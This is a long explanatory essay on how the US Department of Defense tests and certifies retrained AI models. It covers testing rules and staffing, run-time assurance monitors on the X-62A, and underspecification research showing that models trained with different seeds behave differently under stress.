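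Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, is stricter but narrower. It would apply to the ship model if that model were part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, but not if it only sorted photographs for a patrol report. After such a weapon's initial operational testing, any further changes must go through verification and testing to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Engineers must run a regression test, which repeats earlier checks on the changed software, and use automated tools where feasible. They must also look for new operating states, such as a new mode in which the weapon searches for targets, and for changes in how the weapon moves between states. Changes in how it moves between states "may" require a new operational test of the whole system.

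Those terms suit conventional software better than a retrained model. The March ship model could mislabel a tenth of the vessels that the February model labeled correctly, while the drone kept the same modes and switched between them under the same rules. The directive would still require the regression test. It is less clear whether anything would prompt a new operational test, since the model's classifications have changed but the drone's states have not.

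The directive may also be about to change, or may have changed already. As of March, its latest revision dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, then ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline fell on 3 September.

In its February 2025 developmental-test guidebook, which advises government test teams but does not bind them, the Department of Defense warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalize from particular tests. That warning summarizes the case for testing every trained model. The department also says that a revised model "may" need validation and certification again, which leaves the decision to the program. The National Academies took a compatible view in a 2023 report for the Air Force, *Test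 and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*. They treated testing as work that continues throughout a system's life and recommended that the service appoint a senior champion for it.

Together, the rules require programs to plan for retesting and to carry out some of it, but not to run a full operational test of every retrained model. Manual 5000.101 also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. The Pentagon's most detailed rules on operational testing therefore do not cover the general-purpose language models it now wants to adopt fastest.

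### Whether anyone has time to run the tests

In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI Acceleration Strategy that requires it to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. As Kane and Chaudhry explain in an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. The June memorandum again required deployment within about a month.

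The board could presumably waive many of the requirements described above, because they are set by departmental manuals or directives rather than by statute. It could not waive the law requiring major weapon programs to complete initial operational testing before full-rate production, but that law does not require a test of every later software update.

The pace of new releases is itself a problem for testers. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the number of frontier AI suppliers authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a new model every four months, testers would receive two a month, each with a 30-day limit. These models also do many jobs, whereas the ship model only has to recognize ships. The War on the Rocks article argues that the old approach of testing once and deploying indefinitely cannot work for systems that change so often,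 and that the department lacks the staff, computers and methods to replace it.

Developers and government teams test a system during development, and the operational test agencies then test it under realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, oversees the more important programs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink, and Kane and Chaudhry put the cut at roughly half the staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list.

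The officials who assess individual programs told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach the forces with undocumented shortcomings. A halt in work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. This is strong evidence that oversight has weakened, but less direct evidence about how many models the department can test, because the office mainly reviews tests that other organizations run.

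GAO's October 2026 report concerned a different body, the Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's CDAO. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete. The division's staff develop guidance and help other offices apply it rather than test models, so the vacancies leave programs with fewer specialists to consult when they write a test plan.

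For the same report, GAO surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to support an estimate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, Manual 5000.101 requires a monitoring plan for the systems it covers, and a program without one would have trouble noticing that a retrained model had got worse.

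Who will test autonomous systems in the future is also unsettled. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a reorganization that began on 30 September 2026. It recommends watching the Pentagon's new central office for unmanned systems for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A task force with all three jobs would have to judge equipment it was also responsible for deploying. The manual's independent test images offer some protection against this conflict, provided someone outside the task force keeps them.

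More testers would not remove every bottleneck. According to the War on the Rocks article, accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes six to eighteen months, and contracts often fail to give the department the right to train AI on data from its own operations. The department relies on suppliers' benchmarks for evaluation. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a delay of twelve to eighteen months for a single authorization to operate, which is the approval of a system's cybersecurity. None of these figures measures how long it takes to test one retrained model.

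The War on the Rocks article's account of Project Maven, the Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in imagery, shows what the department loses when it does not measure regularly. In the latest public results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations. The military has since used the system far more heavily. The article points out that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has closed or widened, because the department has no independent means of measuring it.

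Process certification needs experts too, so the shortage of them is only a limited argument against testing every model. Inspectors would have to understand the data, the training code and how models vary between runs, and the Pentagon is short of people with these skills.

### Automated tests and retesting by risk

Much of a test can run without a tester present. Engineers can build a test harness, which is software that loads a new model, runs it on a stored set of images and compares its labels with the correct ones. If the harness handles 50 images a second, it can score the March ship model on 10,000 images in 200 seconds. People still have to gather and label those images, but they can reuse most of them in April. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to use automation "to the maximum extent possible", so the department has already accepted automated testing in principle.

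The aviation rule also applies to the harness, because testers rely on it to accept models and an error in it could let a bad model through. But the harness is far easier to check than the pipeline because its task is exactly specified. It must count how many warships the model labeled correctly. Engineers can give it a dummy model whose mistakes they already know and confirm that it returns the right total. DO-330 reflects the same difference by setting lower qualification levels for tools that can only miss an error than for tools that can create one.

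The harness cannot show how an operator reacts to a wrong label or whether vibration blurs the camera. Simulation can cover some of this, including situations too dangerous to stage, but the Department of Defense requires programs to verify, validate and accredit the simulations they use. Flight tests and operator trials are still slow, so programs need a way to decide which models should go through them.

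The saving can be estimated from the average number of campaigns running at once, which is L × T if L models a year each need a full campaign lasting T years. The navy with monthly models for five seas produces 60 models a year, so giving each one a two-month campaign would keep an average of 60 × 1/6, or ten, campaigns running at once. If one model per sea gets a full campaign each year, the average falls to 5 × 1/6, or about 0.8. Two days of test flights for each of the other 55 models would add about 0.3. The navy could then test every model with slightly more than one test team on average, instead of ten.

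The manual supports this approach by requiring test plans to reflect an assessment of risk, but it is hard to decide which updates are risky before testing them. The size of an update is an unreliable guide, because the one-bit change in Summers and Dinneen's experiments shows that a small change in what goes into the pipeline does not guarantee a small change in how the model behaves. An update that adds 400 photographs may therefore need as much testing as one that adds 40,000.

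ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone equipment, the military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum is not specifically about retrained models, but if officials applied a similar rule to them, they would have to decide whether new weights count as a material change when the code, camera and mission are the same. Based on the experimental evidence, the answer depends on how the new model behaves, which officials can find out by running it. Someone who checked only the parts list would probably conclude that there had been no material change.

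Programs can more safely scale the tests to the consequences of an error. A model that sorts old photographs for an archive needs less testing than one that tells a weapon operator which vessel is hostile, whatever the size of the update. Programs can also run every new model through the automated harness, then test it for longer if its score drops unexpectedly or it disagrees with the old model unusually often.

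Counting disagreements requires no labels, so testers can use thousands of new patrol photographs without waiting for people to sort them. But the overall count can be misleading. If warships appear in one photograph in ten, two models that disagree on 2% of all the photographs could disagree on as many as 20% of those with warships. Testers therefore still need labeled images of the objects that matter most.

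The counter-drone memorandum also requires that when one service or agency has cleared a component or obtained a test result, others facing the same threat use the existing documentation to speed up their own approvals. This would save work with trained models too, as long as the services share the identical file and use it in the same way. If the Army retrains the Navy's model on Army photographs, the resulting model has new weights, and the Navy's test is again only indirect evidence.

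These replies are most convincing for a model with a narrow job. Engineers can list the labels a ship classifier may return and collect images for each, while a general-purpose language model can receive almost any request. A program can reduce the problem by approving a language model only for named tasks, such as summarizing maintenance reports, and building a test harness for each. Testers could then run a new release through those tasks within the 30 days. Staff who began using the model to rank targets would need a new approval, because the maintenance tests would not have measured how well it does that.

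## The case for limiting the model from outside while it runs

Process certification and model-level testing are both meant to establish, before a flight, that a new model will behave well. Engineers can also assume that the model will sometimes behave badly, and build the drone so that the model's most dangerous commands have no effect. If a simple component that stays the same from month to month enforces the most important limits, the navy doesn't have to rely on each retrained model to stay within them, and differences between retrainings matter less.

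Suppose a separate learned model, the controller, steers the patrol drone, and the navy retrains the controller every month too. The drone must stay above 100 meters and outside a no-fly zone around an airport.

### How the override works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains a common design called Simplex. The learned controller proposes each command, and a monitor uses the drone's position and speed to check whether it is about to break a limit. If so, a switch sends a command from a backup controller instead. The backup only has to do something simple, such as level the wings and climb, so engineers can verify it far more thoroughly than the learned controller. They also verify the monitor and the switch.

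The monitor can't wait until the drone reaches 100 meters, because a diving aircraft needs height to pull out. Suppose the drone is descending at v meters per second, and the backup needs τ seconds to respond and can then reduce the descent by a meters per second every second. Before it levels off, the drone will lose vτ + v²/2a meters. The learned controller therefore keeps control only while

h − 100 > vτ + v²/2a + m,

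where h is the drone's height and m is a margin for sensor error, the time between checks and any speed the controller adds in the meantime.

Let τ be 0.2, a be 5 and m be 10. If the drone is descending at 20 meters per second, the right-hand side is 54, so the backup takes over at 154 meters. At 30 meters per second, it takes over at 206 meters. A drone descending at that faster speed hasn't broken the limit at 150 meters, but the backup needs 96 meters to recover and the drone is only 50 meters above the limit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a limit now from the smaller set of states in which the system can keep satisfying it. The monitor has to keep the drone inside the smaller set.

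The no-fly zone works the same way, except that the drone turns instead of climbing. An aircraft at speed V and bank angle φ turns in a circle of radius V²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 meters per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 255 meters. A drone heading straight for the boundary must start its turn at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank.

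The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it does this as soon as the danger passes, the learned controller may dive again immediately, and the drone will bounce along just above the floor. Engineers can instead keep the backup in control until the drone meets a separate condition, such as flying level for ten seconds.

None of these calculations uses the learned controller's weights. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't need to repeat the verification when they change the primary controller. An authority can therefore claim that the drone will stay above 100 meters whatever controller the pipeline returns, provided that the sensors work and the assumptions about the aircraft hold. Neither a clean inspection of the pipeline nor a test of one model could support that claim.

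The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, so it can respond whatever the cause of the dive.

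Its designers also had to keep it from stepping in too early. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Frequent interventions are also a problem when a learned controller is poor. If the April controller dives toward the 100-meter floor every few minutes, the backup will keep the drone above it, but the patrol will achieve very little. Hobbs and colleagues do not offer run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

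### The Pentagon's guidance

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to guide a system to a fail-safe condition. The wrapper works with any algorithm that meets its interface requirements, so testers could load a retrained controller without redesigning the wrapper. The department expects this to let testers try riskier maneuvers safely. It also lists drawbacks, including extra computing and more verification, and calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time.

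In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense describes a broader design that switches from a learned model to a less capable but more dependable one. It might switch when an input lies outside the range of the training data, or when a tiny change in the input would sharply alter the output. Unlike the altitude check, these checks depend on the particular model and its training data. April's photographs change the range of that data, and April's weights may be sensitive to different inputs. Engineers would therefore have to recalibrate and retest the switch after each retraining, so this design loses much of the altitude check's advantage.

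The department wants testers to verify that the monitor can detect in real time when the learned model is dependable, that control switches promptly from the model to the backup and back, and that the backup performs adequately. They must also look for harmful interactions between the parts. A new controller could cause one by pushing against a limit in a way the previous controller never did, so the complete system still needs some testing even when the monitor is unchanged.

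NASA's advice for civil aviation is stricter about independence. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) recommend that the monitor be simpler than the function it watches and that it keep working under conditions that make the function fail. If the monitor shared a processor with the learned controller, for instance, a larger retrained controller could slow the monitor down. Brat and Pai also hold that the function itself must still be assured, even with run-time assurance in place.

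### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. In December 2022, two research programs used it for 12 test flights. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers switched the software on board in minutes. An official from one program said the team could update its AI agents with flight data and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues. The official credited the aircraft's safety trip system for this.

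The aircraft then flew practice dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could independently disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights. According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, the aircraft can also disengage the test system on detecting unsafe commands, and its original flight control computer keeps running alongside that system.

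This is good evidence that outside limits let engineers change flight software quickly. It is weaker evidence about retraining, because the number of changed lines does not show how many times the team retrained an agent or how differently the agents flew. Kohler also mentions only the pilots' switch, so the automatic trips may have intervened more often.

The conditions were also favorable. For a planned formation flight with a neural network controller, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists a fixed altitude band, clear weather, scenarios the team had already simulated, and a safety pilot ready to take over. A patrol drone has no safety pilot on board. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. A more recent upgrade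 should let researchers test AI agents with several live sensors, according to *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a closer look at how well the limits themselves hold. In September 2024 they flew 14 test scenarios on the X-62A over five flights, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. Their software blends commands instead of switching between them. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup maneuver, a level turn, and finds the smallest safety margin s along that path. The aircraft then receives

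(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command, with λ = e^(−βs).

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As s falls to zero, λ rises to one and the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how early the backup starts to act.

The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against both limits, although it bobbed up and down near them. The force on the pilot, however, exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's actuators respond in a more complicated way than the software's equations represent. Those equations also treat the aircraft as a point and ignore wind. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on this simplified model, and suggest a larger margin to remove the overshoot. Engineers would not have to recalculate that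 margin each month, because retraining the controller doesn't change how the aircraft responds.

A human pilot gave the unsafe commands in these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a related test with a neural network at the controls, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Warship or ferry

The altitude limit works because the drone can measure its height without the learned controller. A barometer or a radar altimeter gives the same reading whichever weights are loaded. But no comparable instrument can distinguish a warship from a ferry. The drone uses a model to recognize ships because nobody could write a simple rule for doing so.

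*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robotics. Even to check whether a gripper is holding an object, a conventional monitor needs an additional classifier or detector, or a feature extractor hand-built for the task. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises the underlying question of whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for altitude, but a monitor that could correct the ship model's labels would have to recognize ships at least as well as the model does, and the navy would face the same questions about how to approve it.

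Limiting a model from outside also requires a safe backup action, which is hard to find for a model that labels ships. An aircraft flying too low can almost always climb safely, but neither "warship" nor "ferry" is a safe label when the right one is unknown. Holding fire may be a safe backup for a weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to verify, before development, that an autonomous weapon will complete an engagement within the time the commander intended or else end it or get further orders. But staying silent is not a safe backup for a patrol drone whose main job is to report warships.

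Supporters can reply that restrictions on location, time or speed can still limit many of the worst consequences of a wrong label. An armed drone could carry a monitor that blocks any weapon release within ten kilometers of a ferry route. The monitor would protect ferries on the route however badly a retrained model recognizes ships. It would not protect a ferry that has strayed from the route, and it would also protect a warship hiding among the ferries.

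### Independent sensors, abstention and human confirmation

An independent sensor helps most when engineers can compare its measurements with a known fact. In the Collins Aerospace demonstration, a learned component estimated the position of a runway's centerline from camera images, and monitors built on traditional algorithms guarded against the aircraft leaving the runway. A runway's position is fixed and mapped, so engineers can check measurements against it. The nearest equivalent for ships is the radio signal that many civilian vessels use to broadcast their identity, but a crew can switch it off or falsify it.

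Suppose the drone has an infrared camera with its own recognition system. The ship model correctly labels 95% of vessels as military or civilian, and the infrared system 85%. The drone can use the infrared system to withhold a label when the two disagree, which is more useful than always letting it override the ship model, since that would lower accuracy to 85%. If their errors are independent, the two disagree on 18.5% of vessels and agree on a wrong label for only 0.75%, compared with the 5% that the ship model alone gets wrong. But if the infrared system also mislabels every vessel that the ship model gets wrong, the drone still mislabels the full 5%. Testers therefore have to measure how far the errors overlap, and measure it again after each retraining, because the new ship model will make different mistakes.

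A model can also abstain on its own by returning no label when it is unsure. This requires a measure of doubt that still works in unfamiliar conditions. A ship model that relies on wakes could confidently label an anchored warship as a cargo vessel instead of abstaining. Learned monitors that predict such failures are also imperfect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that its classifier is often less than 100% accurate. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) aims for a formal guarantee, but its monitor receives only images, not the system's true state, so its bound holds with a stated probability instead of with certainty. That probability applies only to a defined set of conditions, as does a share claim about a pipeline.

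Both methods need a fallback for difficult cases, usually a person. If the drone photographs 2,000 vessels a day and refers 18.5% of them, an operator receives 370 images, which take about three hours to review at 30 seconds each. The Department of Defense tells testers to check for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias when a person is the backup. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends setting a deadline for each response, since an alert that arrives too late to act on is useless.

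Human confirmation also needs a working radio link, which an adversary may jam, and information the model did not have. An operator who can order the drone to fly closer, or compare the image with a port's schedule, has a real chance of catching the error. If the operator sees only the same hazy photograph, already labeled "warship", the confirmation may add very little.

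## Whether models that pass the same test behave alike in new conditions

An authority that approves a training process once has to assume that later models will behave like the ones it examined. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues, a Google-led group, tested that assumption by retraining models for photographs, medical images, text and hospital records, then comparing them in conditions that the usual test did not cover. Their opening example is an epidemic model with only two adjustable numbers, which makes it much simpler than a neural network.

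### Two epidemics that begin alike

The first number, β, is how many people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were still susceptible. The second, D, is how many days an infected person stays infectious on average. Let I be the number of people infected. Early in an epidemic almost everyone else is susceptible, so infected people cause about βI new infections a day, and about I/D of them recover. The number infected therefore grows at a rate of β − 1/D a day. Researchers can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

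In an illustration with values that are not from the paper, one disease has β = 0.3 and D = 10, so it grows at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. Another has β = 0.7 and D = 2, so it grows at 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a day. Starting from 100 infections, both reach about 740 after ten days.

The two diseases later diverge. While nearly everyone is susceptible, one person with the first disease infects βD = 3 others, and one person with the second infects 1.4. The share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−βDz), which gives about 94% for the first disease and 51% for the second. About 30% of people have the first disease at its peak, compared with less than 5% for the second.

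Many pairs of values for β and D fit the early counts equally well, but a fitting program returns only one. Which pair it returns depends on something arbitrary, such as the values where its search starts, and D'Amour and colleagues show that different starting values lead to different forecasts of the peak. Checking the forecast against a few more early counts would not expose the problem, because both diseases would produce those counts. A doctor could quickly determine which pair is right by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

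### Many models with nearly the same score

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so its training data usually leave far more room for different answers. D'Amour and colleagues write F for the set of models a pipeline can choose from, and F* for the models in F whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest possible. With a small tolerance ε, F* contains every model f for which

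R_P(f) ≤ R* + ε,

where R* is the lowest expected loss of any model in F. The pipeline is underspecified if it can return many members of F* that behave differently on data from outside P.

Suppose one in a thousand of the patrol drone's training images shows a warship at anchor, and two models differ only on those images. If one model misses every anchored warship and the other finds them all, their in-distribution scores differ by 0.1 percentage points. Scores vary that much between training runs anyway, so the team would have no reason to prefer either model.

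*Predicting Is Not Understanding*, a later paper on underspecification, states that without additional assumptions, a score on familiar data cannot guide the choice of a model for unfamiliar conditions. It also describes a way to train several models while forcing each to rely on different features of the data, and reports that standard training misses most of those features. Retraining with new seeds therefore explores only part of F*. This doesn't matter much for a share claim, which concerns only which models the pipeline returns and how often, but it matters more for the universal claim, which a single rare model can refute.

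### The retraining protocol

To measure the effect, the researchers trained a group of models with essentially the same pipeline and data but different random seeds. They confirmed that the models scored about equally on the in-distribution test, so a developer following standard practice would have treated them as interchangeable. Then they ran stress tests and checked three things.

They first compared the spread of scores on the stress test with the spread on the in-distribution test. They also checked whether models with slightly better in-distribution scores did better on the stress test, in which case a developer could simply keep the top scorer. Finally, they looked for evidence that the models differed consistently. A model that relies on wakes will keep missing anchored warships, whereas a model that did badly on fifty photographs by chance may do better on the next fifty. Some of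 the spread on any test comes from the limited number of test examples, as *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found for repeated fine-tunings of a language model.

The random seed matters mainly because it is arbitrary, as D'Amour and Heller (2021) explain in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*. If changing the seed changes how often a model finds warships in haze, then the pipeline does not determine that behavior, and approving the pipeline cannot guarantee it.

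In the 2022 journal version, D'Amour and colleagues count validation as part of the pipeline. Adding a stress test with a pass mark therefore creates a different pipeline, which may reject many models the old one would have released. So the study's results count most heavily against strong certification of a pipeline whose only check is an in-distribution test.

### Fifty classifiers on damaged photographs

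The researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet's own test images, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

The team then tested the models on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies blur, pixelation and other damage to the same test images. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large as on clean images. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 models would typically be about half a point apart on clean images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Sampling error cannot explain this, because with 50,000 test images it contributes a standard deviation of at most about 0.22 points.

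A model's score on clean images did little to predict its score on damaged ones, and a model that scored well on one kind of damage did not necessarily score well on another. With only 50 models, the study could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.28, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Still, a developer who kept the model with the best clean score would have had little reason to expect it to be the most robust.

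Pixelation at this level is a harsh test, however. Average accuracy fell to about 20%, a loss far larger than the differences between models, and no authority would knowingly field any of the fifty in such conditions. Other kinds of damage, such as a change in brightness, produced much smaller differences between models. The experiment shows that a seed can matter much more in new conditions than on the usual test, but it doesn't establish how much more in general.

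A second stress test, ObjectNet, consists of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings, and covers only some of ImageNet's classes. On average, pairs of the ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16.0% of all ImageNet test images, 24.5% of those in the classes that ObjectNet also covers, and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. Disagreement roughly doubled between the last two figures, which are the fairest to compare because they use the same classes.

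Even so, the models got similar numbers of ObjectNet images right, though not the same ones. Many of their disagreements were between two wrong answers, because they mislabeled about three-quarters of the images. Two versions of the ship model could therefore earn the same score in haze while one confuses warships with ferries and the other confuses them with tankers. An acceptance test that recorded only the total score would not reveal the difference.

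The same pattern appeared when the researchers took a larger model, already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task, as the navy does when it buys a general image model and trains it on patrol photographs.

### New cameras and different hospital routines

The medical experiments are closer to a navy's ordinary problems because one of them involved a change of sensor. The team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from several types of camera, including one that had supplied no training images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

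The AUC varied more between models on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether the smaller number of images from that camera explained this, and calculated that chance would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time. With only ten models, though, the spread is uncertain. If the AUCs follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one.

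Some of the differences did not affect the AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the images. Two models assigned similar probabilities of disease to images from familiar cameras but markedly different ones to images from the new camera. If a clinic refers every patient above a fixed probability to a specialist, swapping one model for the other could change which patients it refers. The patrol drone's alert has the same weakness because it depends on whether the score for "warship" reaches 0.80.

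D'Amour and Heller report a similar result for a pipeline that recognizes skin conditions. Overall accuracy varied little between models trained with different random seeds, but accuracy on particular skin types varied more. Trained laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs, so some of those labels may be wrong. Both medical pipelines were research projects that their developers had validated only on randomly held-out data. D'Amour and Heller point out that regulators require further checks of real medical devices, so these experiments do not show that approved devices vary as much.

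Another experiment used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The records contain physiological information, such as blood test results, and operational information, such as when staff ordered the tests. Both help with prediction. For example, a blood test ordered at three in the morning may mean that a nurse was already worried about the patient. But operational information depends on one hospital's routines, so a model that relies on it may make wrong predictions elsewhere.

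The researchers trained 15 models, changed the times and the set of laboratory tests in the records used for testing, and counted how often a model's decision about a patient flipped. Models trained with different seeds mostly changed their decisions about different patients, which suggests that they relied on the operational clues in different ways. A hospital could not have used one model's errors to predict which patients the next model would get wrong. Similarly, an operator who has learned when to distrust the February ship model may have to relearn this for the March model.

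### One hundred readings of the same sentences

The clearest example is an earlier study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs began with the same BERT weights and used the same data. Only the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples changed.

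On sentences like those in the training data, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models got 6,526 right, and all 100 got 526 wrong.

The researchers then used HANS, a stress test that exposes models that take shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of words it contains. This works well on ordinary text, but fails when the same words are rearranged to mean something different. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. On another set, with phrases such as "behind the manager" in the first sentence, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

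Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best models were only moderately good at these sentences. The models behaved reasonably consistently in five of HANS's six main categories, and were nearly perfect where the shortcut gives the right answer. An inspector who tested one of those five could have correctly reported that the pipeline gave stable results there, but would have had no warning about the variation in the sixth.

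The differences between the models are systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that uses sentence structure with some success and another that largely ignores word order. It cites Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that the two groups lie in separate regions of the space of possible weights. Gradually changing one model's weights into another's keeps the loss low if both models are in the same group, but raises it partway through if they are in different groups. Random choices in fine-tuning determined which region a model ended up in, and models in both regions scored about the same on the usual test.

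Researchers had seen this before in artificial tasks. According to McCoy and colleagues, Weber and colleagues trained 50 models on a symbol-replacement task in 2018. All scored above 99% on the usual test, but their scores on the most variable of the other tests ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. BERT's results were more worrying because it was trained on natural text, which nobody had designed to leave out the difficult cases.

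McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models would differ even more if someone also repeated BERT's original training. In the Google study, researchers repeated that training with five different seeds, then fine-tuned each resulting version of BERT 20 times for each task. The seeds used in the original training and in fine-tuning both affected how much the models relied on associations between gender and occupation, such as an expectation that a nurse is a woman. A navy's ship model could therefore change when its supplier retrains the underlying general model, even if the new version has the same published score and the navy keeps its own photographs, code and seed.

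### Failures that every model shares

In the HANS results, all 100 models failed on sentences in the passive voice, scoring between 0% and 4%. Training did not settle how the models handled sentences with subject and object swapped, so a tester could have drawn one that scored 66% or one that scored 0%.

A retrained model's score on a stress test is the average score of all the models the pipeline might return, plus that model's deviation from the average. A change in conditions can lower the average, widen the spread between models, or both. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the scores of two independently trained models has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If the scores also roughly follow a bell curve, that difference stays within ±1.96 × √2 × σ about 95% of the time. The table applies this formula to two results from D'Amour and colleagues and two from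 McCoy and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their figures and is only a rough estimate for the HANS rows, where the scores do not follow a bell curve.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Gap between two runs, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean images | 75.9% | 0.11 points | up to 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | about 20% | 2.4 points | up to 7 points |
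| HANS, passive sentences | 1% | 1 point | up to 3 points |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 19% | 17 points | up to 47 points |

A certifying authority should respond differently to low averages and large gaps. Process certification would suit the passive sentences well. Examiners could find the fault once, require the developers to correct the data or the design, and confirm with a few retrainings that the fault was gone. Repeating the full test on every later model would add little. With the swapped sentences, examiners would learn little about a replacement model from testing its predecessor. If 30% of the ship models from a pipeline fail in harbors, an authority that tests one model there will see no failure 70% of the time. It may then approve a pipeline that produces a bad model about every third month.

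Correcting the two failures also affects accuracy differently. When a shortcut is the best available predictor in the training data, a model that doesn't use it will usually score lower on familiar data. An underspecified pipeline can already produce a model that works better in new conditions and scores about the same on familiar data, so D'Amour and colleagues argue that developers could in principle gain reliability without losing accuracy. They would first have to state the behavior they want and find a way to measure it.

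### From civilian models to radar and sonar

All the models in these experiments were civilian. No published study appears to have trained many copies of a radar, sonar or other target-recognition model with different seeds, confirmed that the copies scored equally, and compared them under stress. The conclusion that retrained military models would differ in the same way is an inference from the civilian results.

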